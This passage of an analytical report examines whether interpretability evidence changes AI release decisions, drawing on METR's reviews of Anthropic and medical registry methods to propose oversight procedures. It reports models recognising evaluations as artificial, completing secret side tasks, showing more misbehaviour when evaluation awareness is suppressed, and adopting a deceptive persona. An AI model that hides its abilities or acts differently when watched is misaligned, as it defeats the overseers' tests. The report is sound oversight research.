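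One of these questions clearly had an influence. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic wrote that internal miscommunications about the matter "became clear only in response to questions from METR", and that the work with METR sped up some changes in its practices. The public can therefore see both answers and Anthropic's explicit claim that METR's question led to the change. METR and Anthropic both describe the episode, so readers don't have to rely on either account alone.

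METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could check those answers against what staff believed. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR was also free to contact other employees privately. METR had completed one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. The interview tested Anthropic's factual claims about the model. METR would have needed different questions, and probably a different employee, to find out whether an internal result had changed a release.

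In its 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside. The redactions had no large influence on METR's conclusions, so the public report probably omits nothing decisive to the risk argument. It may still leave out a great deal about the decision, since the materials METR describes include no minutes of executive meetings and no drafts of a release recommendation.

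METR checked the marked redactions, but it did not assess everything Anthropic had told it privately and left out of the report. For example, Anthropic told METR that the tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR disclosed what Anthropic had told it about the tests in its review.

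The timing also limits what the reviews can show, because METR finished both after the models were public. METR could judge whether the arguments were sound, but an argument written for a later report may differ from the one that persuaded the executives, since people often find better reasons for a decision after making it.

METR did find some signs of how Anthropic handled inconvenient evidence. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to do so within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. A reader could not tell this from the final result alone. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had put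 pressure on them. If a company rechecks only the answers that would complicate a release, its final evidence will tend to support the release.

METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it recommended that Anthropic investigate how often this happened and how it affected the alignment assessment. METR had drawn on the system card, which describes experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness, so those experiments evidently hadn't resolved its concern. It still accepted the overall risk rating, so its conclusion probably didn't depend on them.

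METR's two versions of the 2026 review also show how useful dated drafts can be. METR listed every issue it dropped between the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report: two significant ones, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. Readers can match the list to the revisions. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but METR only reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

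### Critics on the missing thresholds

Some critics have tried to infer Anthropic's thresholds from its wording. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concluded that none of the issues it found rose to "concerning levels". The blogger savvyoverthinking argues in *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* that "concerning" in effect means serious enough to block deployment. If so, Anthropic's conclusion is circular, because readers learn from it that no finding stopped the release, which they already knew from the release.

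Anthropic doesn't use the word so consistently, though. In the sabotage report on the same model, it called the improved ability to complete secret side tasks "concerning", while maintaining that this did not significantly undermine its other conclusions. The card lists the same ability among the issues that do not reach concerning levels. Readers therefore can't treat "concerning" as a reliable threshold, and the critic may still be right that they cannot tell what would have blocked the release.

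*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the newest card, makes a broader version of the complaint. He calls the risk ratings "a function of vibes". In his description, Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen, and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, he asks what higher number would have changed the answer. He still agrees with that decision, tentatively accepts the low rating for misalignment, and thinks the process mostly produces good results. But even when a company's judgment is sensible, outsiders have no rule for working out what it would have decided if the results had been different.

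thezvi's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows why a numerical threshold is useful. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development over a sustained period. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Anthropic might answer that METR's figure refers to a different internal model, though one of fairly similar ability. Both sides can argue about whether the evidence crosses the threshold because they know roughly where it is. By contrast, evaluation awareness was measured at 43%, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether 60% would have delayed the release.

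### Incentives to claim influence or keep quiet about it

Companies have reasons to exaggerate interpretability's role. Investors, recruits and regulators may be reassured that a developer looks inside its models before releasing them. Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 card that interpretability audits become a standard part of safety testing before release, so it has some interest in appearing to benefit from them. Researchers also want their work to look useful, and they often write the sections that describe it.

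This reduces the value of any claim that a finding changed a decision. In the invented table, a company whose evidence only confirmed its decision would claim a reversal 1% of the time. If the prospect of good publicity raised that to 10%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and the claim would raise the chance of influence from 20% to only 33%. Admissions that make the company look worse deserve more weight. One example is Anthropic's statement that it had not used interpretability tools on Opus 4, although this was less damaging to admit by October 2025, when the company could point to its work on Sonnet 4.5.

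Companies also have reasons to conceal real influence. If Alder announced that its release had depended on one steered audit, customers would learn that it had been a close call. Critics could demand that Alder apply the audit result as a standard for its next model. Competitors might learn something about Alder's methods. Anthropic said it made four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report to protect intellectual property, and METR thought the material was commercially sensitive in every case.

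Companies may also withhold information for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of affected organizations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organizations' systems. Publication can also affect later models. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in its training data. A detailed account of which internal signals had stopped a release might reach a future model through its training data too. This is speculative, but a careful company could honestly give it as a reason to say little.

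Because of these incentives, silence is even weaker evidence than the table suggests. If a company whose decision changed would say so only 5% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A reader who started with a 20% probability that the decision changed would lower it to about 19%.

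## Procedures that could show whether the evidence changed the decision

Outsiders can't tell Alder from Birch because each company publishes only one result and one decision. Either company could supply the missing evidence by writing down, before the audit result arrived, what it would do without that result. Doctors have kept such records for decades, partly because insurers want to know whether an expensive scan changes a patient's treatment.

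### How medicine measures a test's effect on treatment

A scan can be accurate and still not change the decision, for example when the surgeon would operate whatever it showed. In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury separated accuracy from usefulness by proposing six levels of efficacy for medical imaging. *Beyond Accuracy*, an article on tests for infectious diseases, explains that each level is necessary but not sufficient alone. The last column of the table below applies the levels to tests of a model's internals.

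| Level | Question about a medical test | Equivalent question about a test of model internals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the scanner produce a reliable image? | Does the tool give consistent readings? |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result separate people with the disease from people without it? | Does it separate flawed models from sound ones? |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease? | Does it change the executives' estimate of the risk? |
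| 4. Therapeutic | Does it change the treatment? | Does it change the release, its date, access or safeguards? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Does the patient do better? | Does the change prevent harm? |
| 6. Societal | Do the benefits to society justify the cost? | Would other safety work have achieved more for the same money? |

AuditBench and the other experiments with planted flaws mostly measured level 2. Whether a finding changed a release is a question about level 4.

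Radiology research has the same gap. In *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, six radiology societies note that much of the field's literature stays at levels 1 and 2, although a test is generally thought to start adding value for patients at level 4. They compare a superb MRI scan of a healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of back pain to an average CT scan of a painter who has fallen off a ladder. The CT scan may do more good, because the painter is much more likely to have an injury that needs treatment.

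The National Oncologic PET Registry measured level 4 on a large scale. PET scans use a radioactive tracer to help locate cancer. Before and after each scan, American doctors in the registry recorded how they intended to manage the patient. In 2008, Hillner and colleagues reported that doctors had changed their intended management after 36.5% of the 22,975 scans in the registry's first year.

German doctors later adopted the design. In the version that *How [18F]-FDG-PET/CT Affects Clinical Management of Patients with Germ Cell Tumors* describes, the doctor wrote on a first form what they would do if the scan were not available, then answered the same questions on a second form once they knew the findings. One university hospital enrolled 4,504 patients in its registry, according to the *Proceedings of the International Cancer Imaging Society (ICIS) 18th Annual Teaching Course*.

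The share of plans that changed depends on what counts as a change. *Impact of 18F-FDG-PET/CT on Clinical Management in Patients with Cholangiocellular Carcinoma* used two definitions for patients with bile duct cancer. The first counted only switches between treating a patient and not treating them. The second also counted switches from trying to cure a patient to relieving their symptoms. Executives who keep similar records would also have to decide whether a two-week delay counts as a change.

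The standard criticism of these registries is that they record intended changes, not actual ones. A doctor may write "surgery" on the second form, and the patient may then refuse it. The forms also can't show what the doctor would have done after another week of thought but no scan.

Doctors studying anal cancer dealt with the first problem by comparing the plan on the request form with the treatment the patient received. In *The impact of 18-fluorodeoxyglucose positron emission tomography*, they graded a scan's impact as high if the aim of treatment changed between cure and relief, and medium if only the method changed. If the plan stayed the same, they graded the impact "low" when the scan gave no reason to change it and "no effect" when the scan contradicted it. On this scale, an audit has low impact if it finds no problem and the company releases the model, and no effect if it reports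 a problem and the company releases the model anyway.

### Logging a provisional decision

A company can copy the registry's method. Its executives read all the evidence except the internals-based results and write down what they would do. They then read those results and write down their decision again. Both times, they should cover every part of the decision: whether to release the model, when, to whom, with what safeguards and at what stated level of risk.

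Comparing the forms shows what the results added to everything else the executives knew. This is close to the counterfactual in which nobody ran the test, except that the executives know a result is coming. They may therefore write "release, subject to the audit", which doesn't commit them to a decision. The German form avoids this problem by asking what would happen if the scan were unavailable. The executives' form should likewise ask what they would do if the results would never arrive and no policy required them.

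The form should also record a probability that the model has a serious flaw, because a finding can change what an executive believes without changing her decision. The clean result in the invented release test had this effect, which is at level 3 but not level 4.

Someone outside the company should hold the first form, so that nobody can rewrite it. In the multicenter trial *Impact of FDG-PET findings on decisions regarding patient management strategies*, investigators faxed their initial plan to a data center before the scan. A company could send an outside organization either the form or a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but no longer matches it if anyone changes a word.

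The procedure fails if the executives already know the interpretability result. A researcher may mention it in conversation, or the executives may learn of it through behavioral tests that it prompted, as in the AuditBench case of AI regulation. The company therefore needs to log which tests researchers ran because of a finding about the model's internals. Otherwise, the first form will reflect the evidence it is supposed to exclude.

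A pair of forms can also miss cases where the decision depended on the audit. Alder's executives would write "hold" and then "release", which shows that the clean audit changed their decision. Birch's executives would write "release" twice. Executives who planned to release the model but would have stopped after a bad result would also write "release" twice.

### Committing to thresholds in advance

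To distinguish those executives from Birch's, the company has to record, before the test, what it would do after a result it may never get. It writes down the measure, the threshold and the action, and gives a copy to an outsider. For example, it might promise to hold the model back if suppressing evaluation awareness raises the rate of misbehavior above 5%, even if the model passes every behavioral test. Everyone involved can see this commitment, which addresses the counterfactual in which the test came out the other way.

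Steering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior to 8–9% at most, so a limit of 5% would have stopped the release, while 10% would have allowed it. But most of the steering vectors gave 5% or less, so a company that doesn't name the vectors in advance could meet either limit by reporting only one of those.

A company can also choose a threshold it has almost no chance of crossing. The testing team should therefore record its estimate of that chance before the test. If the estimate is one in a thousand, the commitment provides little evidence about whether the findings influenced the decision.

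Executives can still waive a threshold they have committed to, so until a result crosses it, the commitment is only a prediction of what they will do. If they then hold the model back, readers have good reason to believe their other commitments. If they waive the threshold, the written waiver shows that this finding was not enough to stop the release.

### Giving different files to different panels

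With parallel panels, one panel gets the full file on a model and another gets the file without the internals-based results, so no one has to imagine not knowing them. Neither panel sees the other's file or decision. The comparison is again between having the results and not having them. A third panel could receive a file with the result reversed, provided that all the panelists know some files are altered and none of them decides the real release.

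To prepare the shorter file from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, an editor would have to do more than delete a chapter, because evidence from the model's internals supported several claims about hidden goals and the argument for each would need rewriting. If the editing were clumsy, the panel would notice that something was missing.

Panels also disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose every panel has a 30% chance of recommending a delay, whichever file it reads. Two panels will then disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, so a single disagreement is very weak evidence that the difference between the files caused it.

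Suppose the internals-based results raise the chance of a delay from 10% to 60%. By the usual formula, an experimenter needs about 14 panels that see the results and 14 that don't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With three people per panel, that requires 84 people whom the company trusts with its secrets. If the results raise the chance only from 10% to 30%, the experiment needs about 62 panels of each kind.

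Panelists may also weigh the stakes differently from the executives, since they lose no revenue from a delay and take no blame for a disaster. In the earlier example, a panel that values releasing a flawed model at −30 would stop the release after an alarm, while executives who value it at −5 would go ahead. The experiment would then indicate that the alarm changed the decision when it hadn't. Former executives, or current ones from another product group, might weigh the stakes more as the company's actual decision-makers do.

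### Replaying an old decision

In a replay, panels of people who don't know what the company did review the file after the event, as it stood on the day of the decision. Each panel's file has the results based on the model's internals included, removed or reversed. The organizers record each panel's decision and reasons. Replay is the only one of these designs that can address a release for which nobody kept a provisional decision.

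Its main weakness is that panelists may recognize the model. If a file described a model that exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems, many of them would think of Claude Mythos Preview, which they know Anthropic withheld. An obscure decision, such as whether to let staff use an early version, is easier to disguise.

The file may also be too large for a panel to read, and a panel that reads only an AI summary tests the influence of the summary rather than the file. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and another nonprofit delegated much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident to AI agents whose judgment the nonprofits considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

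People who know the outcome should separately judge whether a changed decision was a good one. In *18F-fluorocholine PET/CT in patients with occult biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer*, an independent assessor used follow-up data to judge whether changes in treatment had been adequate. A company could have someone judge a delay in the same way, but that person should not sit on a replay panel.

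### A protocol for one release

The designs work better together because the forms record the views of the real decision-makers, and the thresholds cover results those decision-makers didn't get. In the sketch below, the custodian is an outside organization that keeps the records and doesn't advise on the release.

| When | What the company does | What the custodian keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Lists the planned tests, marks those that need access to internals and sets thresholds | The list, the thresholds and the estimated chance of crossing each |
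| During testing | Lets testers share findings with each other but not with the executives | A log of tests and repairs that findings about internals prompted |
| Morning of the decision | Has each executive read the other evidence and fill in a form alone | The first forms |
| Same afternoon | Opens the internals-based results and has each executive fill in a second form before any discussion | The second forms |
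| After the discussion | Makes the decision | The decision and the reasons for it |
| A month later | Reports what it did | The actual date, access and safeguards |
| Six months later | Supplies a disguised file for a replay | The panels' decisions |

The executives see all the evidence before they make the real decision. If the interpretability team finds signs of immediate danger, it should tell them at once, even though this spoils the comparison for that release, because safety matters more. The custodian should record when it did so.

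The company also needs forms for repairs to the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a finding leads to retraining in April, the file for the May decision may contain only clean results. Executives would then write "release" on both forms, even though the finding had delayed the model by a month.

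Suppose two executives share the decision, as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do at Anthropic. Both write "release on May 1" on their first forms and promise to hold the model back if steering raises misbehavior above 5%. The result is 7%. Both then write "hold", and the company releases a retrained model on June 10. This would be strong evidence of influence, because the same people changed their decision within hours, for a reason they had given in advance, and the company acted on it. If the result had been 2%, the only evidence of influence would be their promise to hold the model back.

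### Few releases and forms written for show

The American registry had thousands of scans, but an AI company may make only eight major releases in a year. If internals-based results change 10% of its release decisions, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight decisions would change. Even after a year with no changes, the true rate could be as high as about 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

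Companies could collect more data by filling in forms for smaller decisions, such as whether to let staff use a model, widen access or continue a training run. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview left no time for panels, but a form takes only minutes. The smaller decisions help show how evidence affects major releases only if executives treat evidence similarly in both.

An executive who wants interpretability to look important could also write "hold" on her form before every clean result and "release" afterward. The custodian can compare her first form with what the company was doing at the time. If the company had already booked the launch event and reserved the computers, she probably didn't intend to hold the release.

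A lottery would discourage executives from writing "hold" when they don't mean it. Suppose that whenever the first forms are marked "hold", there is a 10% chance that the company must wait an extra week, whatever the results show. The average delay is 0.7 days, which executives with real doubts would tolerate more readily than those who are pretending. A lottery can't enforce a provisional "release" in the same way, because nobody should bind a company to release a model before reading all the evidence.

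The protocol may also create some of the influence it measures. An executive who has promised in writing to stop at 5% will find it harder to go ahead at 7%. That helps if the aim is safer releases, but the record then can't show how much the same evidence influenced earlier decisions, when nobody had to make such promises.

### Who could run or verify the protocol in late 2026

No AI developer appears to have published a before-and-after record of a release decision. By November 5, METR had listed reviews of risk reports, tests of monitoring systems and evaluations of new models, but judging by their titles, none appears to include such a record.

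METR's staff at Anthropic are probably in the best position to show whether interpretability evidence changed a deployment decision. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six of them had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

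It is unclear whether this access covers the executives' deliberations. The risk assessment teams prepare evidence for the executives, so METR could have the same access as those teams and still not attend the meeting where the executives discuss it. METR also cannot see legally privileged information, which could include part of the meeting's record if lawyers advise there. Sealed forms would remove the need for METR to attend.

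Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs approval to publish. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A firm that could lose other business with a client has a reason not to report that the client's executives ignored their own tests.

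OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that are mostly about models and safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyze model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it may produce the kind of interpretability evidence whose influence this report examines.

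Transluce comes closest to studying the decisions themselves. It will first examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, with information on "how evaluation results inform model release decisions". Even if they do, a general account of the process would not show whether a particular result changed a particular release.

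The assessors also depend on OpenAI for access to staff. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and considers the access well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

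OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases for models during training and internal use, and Transluce will see some of the documentation. The argument in a safety case may not be the one that persuaded the executives. OpenAI could make the safety case more informative by writing one version before looking at the internals-based results and another afterward. If the first version already justified going ahead, the argument didn't depend on those results.

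An outsider could check both versions through what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls a confirmatory assessment. This examines how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions are well supported. It would not show whether the executives would have decided differently without those conclusions.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance. That doesn't obviously include why executives approved a release. But the act also requires developers to implement a published safety framework that covers internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*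 (2026). If a company included the before-and-after forms in its framework, the auditor would have a reason to ask for them.

The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The public may learn little from what the auditor sees. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision explicitly giving a state body the right to the unredacted reports. Developers must keep those reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, but replaying the decision would also require the original decision file.

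The White House accord takes effect sooner but is voluntary. Its signatories agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord sets no common method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the auditor's task does not expressly include reviewing release deliberations. Each company also agreed to have an independent board committee oversee the controls and receive the auditor's reports.

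On December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A committee with authority over the executives could require them to fill in the forms for the next release and have the auditor hold the sealed copies.
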